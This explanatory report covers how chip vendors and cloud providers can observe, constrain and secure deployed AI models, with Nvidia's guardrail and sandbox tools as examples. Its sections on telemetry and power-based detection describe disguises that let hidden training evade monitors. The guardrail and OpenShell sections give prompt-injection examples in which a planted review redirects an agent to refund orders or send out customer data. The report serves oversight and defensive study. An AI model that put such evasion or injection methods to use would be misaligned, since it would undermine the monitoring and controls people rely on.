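# How chip vendors and cloud providers influence the safety of deployed AI models

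## Who supplies computing power, and where do they touch a deployed model?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialized chips, and most AI developers rent computing power, or "compute", from other firms. Chip vendors such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei design and sell the processors. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out machines in their data centers. The choices these compute suppliers make about software, default settings, contracts and access can affect how safely another firm's model behaves once the public is using it, even if the suppliers had no part in making it.

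### Training, inference and the supply chain

In training, a developer runs very large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until it performs well. In inference, the finished model takes an input, such as a customer's question, and produces an output. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that one training run needs far more compute than one inference, but inference takes up most of the world's AI compute because so many people use the models. It cites older estimates from Nvidia and AWS that inference makes up 80 to 90% of the workload. The split is different at the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at roughly half inference and half research and training.

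The hardware passes through several companies before it runs a model. A vendor designs the chip. A foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan for the most advanced chips, makes it using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. A server maker builds the chips into servers, and a cloud provider or another owner installs them in a data center with power, cooling and networking. A developer then trains a model on them, and a deployer, which may be the same firm, offers the model to users. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the chip vendor's immediate customer can be the server maker, so the vendor may not sell directly to whoever runs the model.

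*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organization upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The paper extracts relationships among about 9,700 organizations from more than 13,000 public documents and describes them as a network, because one firm can occupy several positions. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips (TPUs), runs a cloud, and trains and deploys the Gemini models. In October 2026 it also moved further into selling chips. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that Oracle became the first major cloud outside Google to offer them.

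### Three ways to run the same chatbot

Suppose a furniture retailer wants a customer-service chatbot that answers questions about orders and can issue small refunds. It builds the chatbot on an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer has no further involvement after publishing the weights. The retailer can deploy the model in three ways, and the compute supplier's role differs considerably between them.

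The retailer can buy its own servers, as Epoch AI notes some companies do for greater control or data privacy. The chip vendor still has a role after the sale, because chips need drivers, firmware and programming libraries, which the vendor keeps updating with bug fixes and security patches. The vendor or the server maker may also sell a support contract. But the retailer decides whether to install the updates, which version of the model to run, and whether to add guardrails (software that checks or blocks inputs, outputs or actions).

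The retailer can instead rent machines and install the same model on them. This is raw compute rental, or infrastructure as a service. The cloud provider supplies the building, electricity, network connection and physical security, and keeps the hardware working. The retailer is still responsible for the model and its guardrails. The provider may itself be renting the machines. Microsoft, for example, rents some compute from smaller cloud providers and rents it out to its own customers.

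The retailer can instead use a managed model service, in which the cloud provider runs the model and the retailer only sends it requests. All the biggest clouds that rent out AI compute offer such services, for open-weight models as well as for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The provider loads the weights and maintains the software that serves them, and it can screen requests and responses and withdraw a model version. The arrangement can also leave the model's developer with a smaller role. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that OpenAI historically received only 20% of the revenue from OpenAI products that Microsoft hosted, and has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026.

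| | Own servers | Rented machines | Managed model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Retailer | Usually the cloud provider | Usually the cloud provider |
| Who installs and updates the model | Retailer | Retailer | Cloud provider |
| What the supplier provides after the sale | Software updates, repairs, support | Hosting, power, network, physical security, support | All of the hosting, plus the running model |
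| Who can filter messages | Retailer | Retailer | Cloud provider and retailer |

Much of the policy literature focuses on the middle column. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a compute provider as a firm that gives customers hardware to use flexibly. This definition excludes services that offer ready-made models, though the paper notes that its proposals could help there too. The exclusion is awkward for the safety of deployed models, because suppliers come closest to a model's behavior when they offer it as a managed service.

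### Which harms count

Downstream safety concerns whether a model in use avoids harmful outputs, misuse, theft and actions its operators did not intend. The retailer's chatbot might tell a customer to mix two dangerous cleaning products. A fraudster might use it to write convincing scam messages. An intruder might copy the order records the chatbot can read, or the retailer's customized version of the weights. The chatbot might also grant refunds that nobody authorized.

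Heim and colleagues list much larger harms at the upper end: the theft of valuable model weights, attacks on a widely used model that could shut down dozens of critical services nationwide, and an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. Misuse of open-weight models has meanwhile become cheap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input. It studied security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. Anyone who can rent or buy suitable machines can run such a model, and no developer can refuse them access.

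Energy use, copyright in training data and the working conditions of data labelers are also problems in the AI supply chain, but they fall outside downstream safety. Market power does too, except where it lets a supplier influence how its customers run their models.

### Leverage and responsibility

Leverage is what a supplier can make a customer do, while responsibility is what the supplier ought to do or is legally required to do. They have different sources, and a supplier can have a lot of one and little of the other.

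Suppliers have leverage over customers that depend on them. A customer that cannot easily buy chips or rent machines elsewhere will accept conditions that it would otherwise reject. Cen and colleagues treat the links in their network as a map of power because the links show who relies on whom for scarce inputs.

Responsibility is harder to assign. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes that it should follow each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. Suppose a stranger uses a cleverly worded message to get a retailer's chatbot to reveal a customer's address. The chip vendor contributed general-purpose hardware, knew nothing about this chatbot, and could hardly have prevented the leak without a measure that also affected all its other customers. By these criteria it bears very little responsibility, even if the retailer depends on its chips.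 A cloud provider running the model as a managed service would bear more, because it operated the serving software and could have screened the output. The retailer would remain responsible in either case, since the proposal considers the other actors without reducing the duty of the firm that uses the AI.

In practice it is often unclear who knew what. According to the same work, companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and some risks arise only when different firms' components interact, so no single firm could have foreseen them. Hopkins and Klyman, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), add that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy needed to identify, isolate and correct a failure. If the leaked address came from an odd interaction between the open-weight model and the cloud's serving software, the retailer may never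 learn the cause.

The law has started to divide these duties. In Europe, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU AI Act gives obligations to participants along the supply chain and treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as that system's provider. The revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to makers of defective components and software. In that work's view, recording a downstream firm as the owner of a deployed system does not by itself make the firm responsible for layers it cannot control. This guards against leaving a small deployer with a legal burden and no means of making its suppliers act.

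Cloud providers already have some duties regarding what their customers do. Heim and colleagues mention laws that require providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material, as well as data protection rules and laws against terrorist content. None of these concerns the behavior of an AI model as such. Heim and colleagues also want cloud providers to act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators.

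### How concentrated the supply is

Suppliers' leverage depends partly on how many there are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the five designers' total. Google shipped 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei together shipped fewer than 600,000.

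Nvidia's lead is under some pressure. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much TPU compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Nvidia also depends on a few buyers. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's top four or five customers brought in about half of its data center revenue, which gives those customers leverage over the company.

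Chip ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. These estimates draw on company disclosures, analysts and press reports, and most of the uncertainty intervals around the chip sales numbers span a factor of about two. The figures will also date quickly, because total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

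The 71% figure is not the five companies' share of the rental market, because Meta has no cloud division and Google divides its chips among its own research lab, its other products and its cloud customers. Smaller clouds that specialize in AI, often called neoclouds, make up much of the remainder. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity, and there are at least dozens of others.

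The largest AI developers depend most on their suppliers. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both owned very little of that hardware. Only a few companies could supply that much. But most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs, according to Epoch AI. The furniture retailer needs a tiny fraction of what those labs use and can choose among many clouds, so a supplier that tried to impose strict safety conditions on it could lose the sale.

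The location of computing power matters for any law that would work through suppliers. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI compute installed worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. American rules on data centers would therefore reach most of the world's AI compute, but would do little about a model running in China.

### Why computing power attracts governance

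Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier for governments to regulate than data, algorithms or skilled people, the other ingredients of AI.

Large AI data centers are detectable because they use a lot of power and need construction permits, cooling plants and grid connections. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported in September 2026 that the group's data center explorer covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. But observers would need information from the owner to know which models run inside a site.

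Computing power is excludable. To use a chip, a person must possess it or rent it from whoever does, and the possessor can cut off a renter's access. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy published model weights at almost no cost, and the publisher cannot recall the copies.

Regulators can quantify computing power by counting chips and measuring their speed in operations per second, so they can write rules with numerical thresholds. They have no comparable unit for the talent of a research team.

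Few firms make the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC fabricates the large majority of them. A rule that binds these few firms can affect everyone who buys from them.

These properties make the strongest case for governing large training runs and very large deployments, and they fit the retailer's chatbot poorly. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance will be less effective for small deployments, especially when the weights are freely available, because one copy of a model can run on relatively little hardware. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), Heim, Anderljung and Belfield go further and recommend exempting small-scale compute from such rules, to protect privacy and avoid burdening harmless users. That would exempt many ordinary uses of AI, including some that can do damage, as the cheap attacks on Firefox suggest.

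A cloud provider can still disconnect a small customer if it has a reason to look at that customer. It is harder for a supplier to intervene when the retailer runs a model on its own server. An eight-chip Nvidia machine of the H100 generation draws about ten kilowatts, and nobody outside the retailer needs to know which model it runs.

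## What can a supplier see, and what can it switch off?

A supplier sees least of the furniture retailer's chatbot when it runs on the retailer's own servers, more when it runs on rented machines, and most when it runs in a managed model service. The supplier's ways of stopping the chatbot increase in about the same order.

### What each supplier can observe

A chip vendor knows its direct buyer, which is often a server maker. After the sale, it learns only what the chip's owner sends back. Nvidia offers a service for this called Fleet Intelligence, which uses a small program on each machine to stream measurements to Nvidia's cloud. These include power, heat and network activity, according to the trade publication Converge Digest, and the program can read data but cannot change the machine's settings. Nvidia presents the service as a way to find failing parts and make better use of a fleet.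 It is optional, so an owner with something to hide can leave it off.

A cloud provider that rents out machines knows much more. Heim and colleagues compared the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. Providers routinely hold names, payment details and internet addresses, though a customer can fake many of these. They also record which machines a customer rented and for how long. The customer can hardly falsify these records, because the provider's own systems produce them. Providers track power use and traffic between machines for maintenance, and some also log how busy each chip's processing units and memory are. They generally do not inspect the customer's code or data.

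So the cloud provider could tell that the retailer rents eight chips, that they are busiest in the evening, and that small amounts of data flow to and from the internet all day, but not whether the chatbot's guardrail is on.

The provider of a managed model service knows the exact model version and can technically read every prompt and output, although contracts and privacy law limit what it reads and keeps. Because the account belongs to the retailer, the provider may know nothing about a person chatting with the bot beyond the text of the chat. It also does not learn what anyone does with an answer.

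### What each supplier can stop

The managed service has the most precise control. It can refuse a single request, revoke one access key, withdraw a model version or close the whole account. A firm that only rents out computing power has less precise control. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that closing accounts was easy and already common, but that a provider could not block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. It could shut down a suspicious job or reduce the customer's share of machines. If the retailer also keeps its website and order records with the same cloud provider, closing the account over the chatbot's output would take those down too. A customer who runs an open-weight model can usually load another copy on a competitor's machines.

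The chip vendor can refuse new orders, end technical support, stop supplying updates and terminate software licenses. None of this stops a server that already works. Installed drivers keep running without updates. A customer that loses a license loses the legal right to use the software, but the software still runs unless it checks for a valid license. Withholding updates could even make matters worse, because without security patches the customer's model and data are easier to steal.

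Nvidia denies that its chips have a remote off switch. Reber writes on the company's blog, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". If that is right, Nvidia can do nothing about a chip that its owner runs offline. Proposals to build limits or location checks into chips are meant to change this.

| | Chip vendor, after the sale | Raw compute rental | Managed model service |
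|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and billing | Direct buyer, often a server maker | Paying customer | Paying customer |
| Chip-hours | Only if the owner shares data | Yes | Yes |
| Power and network patterns | Only if the owner shares data | Yes | Yes |
| Software versions | Driver and firmware, if the owner shares data | Firmware and the cloud's own software | Everything, including the model |
| Prompts and outputs | No | Not normally | Technically yes |
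| What it can stop | New sales, support, updates, licenses | Accounts, machines, whole jobs | Accounts, access keys, model versions, single requests |
| What it cannot stop | A chip running offline | The same model on another firm's machines | Use of answers it has already delivered |

### Counting operations

Some AI laws depend on a number that a cloud provider can estimate from its own bills, the count of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice (utilization) and the time. Take 10,000 chips of the H100 class, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilization for 90 days:

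10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This cluster would pass that threshold after 29 days. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations. The cluster would take 289 days to reach that, and a customer who wanted to reach it in 90 days would need about 32,000 chips.

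The provider knows precisely how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but is less certain of their speed and utilization. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same 10^26 operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s. They assume 34% utilization, and their figures imply a chip speed of only about 6 × 10^14 operations per second. Speed also depends on the precision of the numbers the chip processes. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's older A100 as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit ones. Even at full utilization, the example cluster could perform only 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which seems to rule out a 10^26 training run. But if the customer switched to a number format that doubled the speed, the limit would rise to about 1.6 × 10^26.

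Customers' declarations may not match the count either, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A customer could also move a half-trained model from one cloud to another so that no provider's total reaches the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, since the training done on each cloud would still need a very large cluster.

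Providers can measure utilization with counters on the chips. An inspector who does not trust the chips' owner might prefer a power meter, but power is a poor guide to the amount of work. The energy an operation uses varies with the values in the calculation, the number format and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. On A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that in the worst case a power reading could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format, so the reading set no effective limit. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 of capacity. If that figure carried over to the example cluster, the hidden work would amount to about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, as much as the whole training run. Further checks, such as rerunning the declared work under known conditions, lowered the bound on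 hidden work to 0.059 of capacity at best.

All of this concerns training. If the customer uses the same 10,000 chips to serve a finished model, the calculation can give the same 3.1 × 10^25 operations, but a supplier can't tell from that total what people do with the model. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or word fragment) needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 10^14 operations, whether it explains a refund policy or helps a fraudster write to a pensioner.

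The total does indicate the scale of a deployment, meaning how many copies of a model are running and how fast. This is useful if someone already knows that the model is dangerous. But a small user's total is too low to stand out. At 40% utilization, the retailer's eight chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^22 operations in 90 days, or 1/400 of the EU threshold.

### Telling training from inference

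Since the count alone does not distinguish a training run from a busy chatbot, researchers have used metadata to try to tell them apart. The crudest method relies only on what the customer orders, since someone who rents tens of thousands of chips joined by a very fast network is probably training something large. Heim and colleagues add finer clues: training keeps the chips steadily busy, sends data between them in regular patterns and exchanges little with the internet. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if the consequence is a report to a regulator.

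Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a provider could detect training from data that Nvidia's AI chips, called GPUs, already supply. They read nine built-in counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. None of the counters gives access to the model or its data. A classifier trained on the readings distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. The main physical reason is that training also works backwards through the model to adjust its weights, so it takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text.

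The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. At that rate, a cloud provider that checked 10,000 ordinary jobs once each would get about 300 false alarms, possibly to find a handful of undeclared training runs. The classifier looks useful as a first filter, but it would be reckless to cut somebody off because of a flag.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier. In the last round, the evader knew how the classifier worked internally. One trick was to train in four-second bursts that straddled two five-second measuring windows, so neither window looked mostly like training. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguises that were new to the classifier. But it was at least 99.6% for disguised training spread over several chips, which is the more important case because large models need many chips.

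These results suit a cloud provider watching a tenant, because the tenant controls the programs on a rented machine but not the machine itself. A machine's owner could forge the counters to deceive a regulator, so the method would need tamper-proof readings. Several researchers have therefore turned to sensors outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models new to the classifier. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed inference with small updates to a few added weights. An improved detector caught it 48 to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of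 the time once they added a rule for the brief dip in power that accompanies each update.

An inspector can also record what the declared work looks like and flag anything else, which avoids having to predict every trick. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with a small model and flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, after a median of three seconds. But the method can fail if the original recording includes training. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the check missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no warning that anything was wrong.

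A single power meter on a data center's supply would be simpler than a probe on every chip. The power draw of a large training run rises and falls about once per second, because the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used this pattern to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each cycle, but 87% of runs disguised this way were still detected after a day of observation. In a small test, this disguise also required 93% more computing to reach the same result. However, the power traces were simulated, because the researchers had no measurements from a real facility. Some kinds of inference, such as processing a large batch of documents offline, might also produce the same pattern and cause false alarms.

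There is good evidence that suppliers can spot large, undisguised training runs, and disguising a run seems to be costly. This ability is much less useful for downstream safety. The retailer's chatbot and a fraudster's would both be classified as "inference", and a customer who fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove its refusals would probably look much like one who fine-tunes it on furniture catalogs. The distinction between training and inference may also lose some of its legal importance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that models now gain ability from extra inference compute and from cheap adaptation after training, and that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

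### Confidential computing and attestation

To learn more, a cloud provider would have to look inside the customer's machine, and a growing set of hardware features exists to prevent exactly that. On an ordinary rented machine, the provider's hypervisor, the software that divides hardware among customers, can read data passing between the main processor (CPU) and the GPU, as *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes. Confidential computing removes this access. The customer works in a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off part of the computer whose memory the CPU encrypts with keys that the hypervisor never holds. The GPU then has to join the sealed area. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how Nvidia's H100 does so, partly by experiment because Nvidia publishes few details:

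1. The GPU starts up in stages. Each stage checks Nvidia's digital signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, so an intruder cannot slip in an altered version.
2. The driver in the customer's virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret. From it they derive 44 keys, which protect the different paths between them.
3. A firewall closes the GPU's protected memory to the host and hides most of its control settings. When Gu and colleagues scanned the settings from the host, 7.94% of the fields returned a value in normal mode and 0.02% in confidential mode.
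4. The GPU produces an attestation report, a signed list of fingerprints of its firmware and configuration. The signing key derives from a secret that Nvidia fixed in the chip at manufacture.
5. The customer's software, or a verification service, checks that the signature leads back to Nvidia and that nobody has revoked the certificates. It then compares the fingerprints with reference values from Nvidia.
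6. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state and send it work. Data and commands cross the gap in encrypted form, and the GPU decrypts them inside its protected memory.

The CPU needs its own attestation. In the arrangement that Intel describes, Intel's service verifies the CPU side and Nvidia's verifies the GPU.

Protection has improved with newer chips. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which expected the next generation to do both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes that generation as protecting prompts, outputs and model weights throughout, including on the links between chips. Some leaks may remain. Gu and colleagues found that an H100's host could still read some information about the commands sent to the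 GPU and might infer the size of data transfers from their timing. They reported this to Nvidia.

Confidential computing hides a good deal from a cloud provider. The provider can still see the customer's account, the chip-hours and the power draw, but the firewall probably also hides many of the on-chip counters that a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's needs. The provider can still switch the machine off, because confidential computing protects secrecy and guards against tampering but does not guarantee that the machine will stay on.

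The same design lets a customer prove things that the cloud cannot check for itself. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that the retailer's chatbot runs with an approved guardrail. The CPU's attestation includes a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, signed by the hardware so that the retailer cannot forge it. The GPU's report would not be enough, because it identifies Nvidia's firmware and driver but not the retailer's model. The retailer could build a software package that contains the guardrail and loads only approved weights, and an auditor would inspect the package once and record its fingerprint. A matching fingerprint in a later attestation would show that the same package had started, without revealing customers' messages or the weights to anyone, including the host, which lacks the keys to read them.

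Such a proof shows only which software started. A properly installed guardrail can still miss a harmful answer, and the retailer could be running a second chatbot elsewhere without the guardrail. In 2024 Heim and colleagues described proofs of this kind, such as proof that a developer had run a particular safety test, as promising but not yet validated in everyday use.

Attestation also gives the chip vendor a role after the sale. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* shows the company supplying the reference values, the revocation checks and a central verification service. Nvidia announced that users would need an account and an access key for these services from August 15, 2025. If Nvidia revokes a chip's certificate, verification fails, and Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells the user to stop using the device or software and get a replacement. The chip can still compute, so revocation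 would not stop a retailer that doesn't need attestation. But an AI supplier could lose a hospital as a customer if the hospital requires a valid attestation before it sends any patient records.

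## What safety features do chip vendors put in their software and reference designs?

The furniture retailer can download a free guardrail for its chatbot from Nvidia, which made its chips. Nvidia publishes software that filters messages, tests models for weaknesses and confines AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with files, websites and other software. Much of this software is open source, so the retailer can run it on its own servers or on rented machines.

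### Nvidia's tools for testing and filtering

NeMo Guardrails is a software library that runs checks, or "rails", on what passes between the user and the model. The paper that introduced it, *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), presents these rails as a supplement to the refusals that developers train into a model. The rails work with any model, so a deployer can change what its chatbot may do without retraining the model.

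The library controls when a check runs, but it often needs a second model to judge the message. Nvidia supplies classifiers for this. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), a paper about a competing guardrail, describes two of them. One has 8 billion parameters, covers several languages and builds on Meta's Llama 3.1. The other has 4 billion, builds on Google's Gemma 3 and applies safety rules that the customer writes. In August 2026 Nvidia added a classifier that also judges images, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi et al., 2026).

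A scanner called garak tests a chatbot's model before the chatbot is released to the public. It sends the model many known attacks, such as attempts to make it ignore its instructions, and uses automatic detectors to score the replies. It doesn't block anything, and a model that passes can still be vulnerable to attacks that garak doesn't include.

Nvidia also packages models with the software needed to serve them, and calls these packages NIM. Some classifiers come in this form, including Nvidia's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*, so the retailer could run one beside its chatbot without building its own serving system.

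### One message through the guardrails

Suppose a customer sends the chatbot a photo of a cracked table and asks for $40 back. Nvidia's *Guardrail Types* lists five points at which the library can intervene:

1. Input. Before the chatbot's model receives the message, a classifier checks the text and photo for harmful content. Another check looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The library can also mask personal data, such as a phone number.
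2. Retrieval. The chatbot looks up the refund policy and some product information. A check can discard untrustworthy passages, such as a product review in which somebody has planted an instruction to refund every order in full.
3. Conversation. The retailer can write rules about the order of events, for example that the chatbot must get an order number before it discusses money.
4. Tool use. The model asks the payment software to refund $40. A check compares the amount and the order with the retailer's limits before the request goes through, and can inspect the result that comes back.
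5. Output. The last checks look at the draft reply for harmful content, private data and statements that the refund policy does not support.

The fact check in the last step needs its own model. Nvidia has published a worked example that uses Meta's Llama Guard to moderate content and AlignScore to test whether the retrieved text supports the answer.

None of this happens until the retailer configures it. Nvidia notes that most users choose input and output checks. Those two would leave a serious gap for this chatbot, because the model could grant an unauthorized refund and then write a harmless message about it. The retailer would need the tool-use check to stop that, and it would have to set the refund limit itself because Nvidia doesn't know what a reasonable refund is.

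The checks also cost money. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) criticized NeMo Guardrails for relying heavily on large general-purpose models to decide what to do next, with no control over the cost of a request, so a simple question could cost much more than expected. Small dedicated classifiers partly address this problem.

### How well the classifiers work

Singh and other Nvidia researchers compared their new classifier with the strongest suitable rival on each of several public tests. Most scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect F1 score is 1.

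| Test | Nvidia's classifier | Best rival tested |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with images, F1 | 0.81 | 0.68 (Gemma 3) |
| Text requests, F1 | 0.85 | 0.89 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Text replies, F1 | 0.83 | 0.86 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Multilingual requests, F1 | 0.854 | 0.853 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Multilingual replies, F1 | 0.847 | 0.817 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Rules written by the customer, F1 | 0.85 | 0.83 (Granite Guardian 3.3) |
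| Harmless images and documents flagged | 3.0% | 2.6% (Llama Guard 4) |
| Time to check an image with text | 76 ms | 118 ms (Llama Guard 4) |
| Time to check text against custom rules | 33 ms | 44 ms (Llama Guard 4) |

The classifier beat its rivals on images, where the best of them was the general-purpose model Nvidia built it from. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard did better on text alone. The classifier adds a delay that customers would hardly notice, although Singh and colleagues measured it with one request at a time. It can also explain its decisions in a slower mode, which helps auditors but did not consistently improve accuracy.

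Even with a 3% false-alarm rate, most of the classifier's alarms could be false, because most of the retailer's customers are harmless. Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 messages with photos, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 81 of those. It would also flag about 297 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. The retailer might get even more false alarms, because documents caused most of them in Nvidia's tests, and customers who want refunds send photos of receipts. The classifier tends to mistake forms and scanned pages for private information.

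Nvidia has released the weights and much of the training data for its new classifier, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, so outsiders can repeat the classifier tests. Independent results for a complete guardrail system, from input check to tool-use check, would be more useful to a deployer such as a retailer, but they are hard to find. Nvidia leaves that testing to the deployer. *NeMo Guardrails* tells developers to test their rails thoroughly before deploying them, and the classifier's model card calls for further tests on data from the intended use.

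### Confining an agent

Nvidia's newer safety software, OpenShell, limits what an agent can access, regardless of what the agent writes. Nvidia introduced it at its developer conference in March 2026 (Waters, 2026, *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents*) and by late September was describing it as broadly available. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* dates version 0.1.7 to November 3, so the software is still new.

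OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. Nvidia lists four kinds of control:

- The agent can read and write only in approved folders.
- It can connect only to approved internet addresses and services.
- It cannot give itself administrator rights or make certain dangerous requests to the operating system.
- It holds placeholders instead of real passwords and access keys. OpenShell substitutes the real key only when a request goes to an approved destination.

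If the planted product review leads the retailer's agent to try to send the customer list to a stranger's server, OpenShell blocks the connection because the server is not on its list of allowed servers. The wording of the attack makes no difference because OpenShell enforces its rules outside the agent's process, where, as Nvidia points out, the model's output cannot influence them.

A separate component, the supervisor, checks each outgoing request and handles the keys. Another, the policy prover, uses formal logic to check that an agent's permissions stay within a limit set by the organization, according to Nvidia. This could catch cases where employees add permissions one at a time until the agent can reach something it should not. The prover cannot check whether the limit itself is sensible.

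OpenShell would do little about some of the retailer's other problems. It may well let through a refund for the wrong amount, because the agent is allowed to use the payment service. It also does not check what the chatbot tells customers about mixing cleaning products. Nvidia warns that isolation reduces risk but cannot eliminate it.

A hardware layer called Sentry can monitor the agent from Nvidia's BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. An agent that escaped its sandbox and took over the main computer would still not control this processor. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of a violation. Sentry is optional and requires the BlueField-4 hardware.

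### What a reference design specifies

A reference design is a blueprint for combining parts into a working system. Customers, server makers and software firms that copy one don't have to work out which parts fit together, and they may copy its safety measures too.

Nvidia has published a reference design for companies that want agents to work for long periods without supervision. According to Nvidia's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?*, the design gives each agent a managed computer, separate from employees' laptops and the company network. A signed record specifies which task the agent may do, with which tools and for how long. The employee who sponsors the agent can revoke that permission.

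Nvidia's *Security And Governance Model* sets out which safety measures belong to which stage:

| Safety measure | Status in the design |
|---|---|
| Company login, approved software images, activity logs | Baseline |
| List of permitted network destinations | Baseline |
| Human review before an agent changes official records | Baseline |
| Sandbox, using OpenShell "or equivalent" | For autonomous agents in production |
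| Signed policies and isolated access keys | For autonomous agents in production |
| Confidential computing | Optional |
| BlueField or similar network processors | Optional |

The design has two phases and adds the sandbox only in the second. If an attacker tricks an agent in the first phase, the company still has its network list, human review and logs. In the second phase, the sandbox also checks each action as the agent takes it. Nvidia warns that the layers depend on one another, so removing one leaves the rest insufficient.

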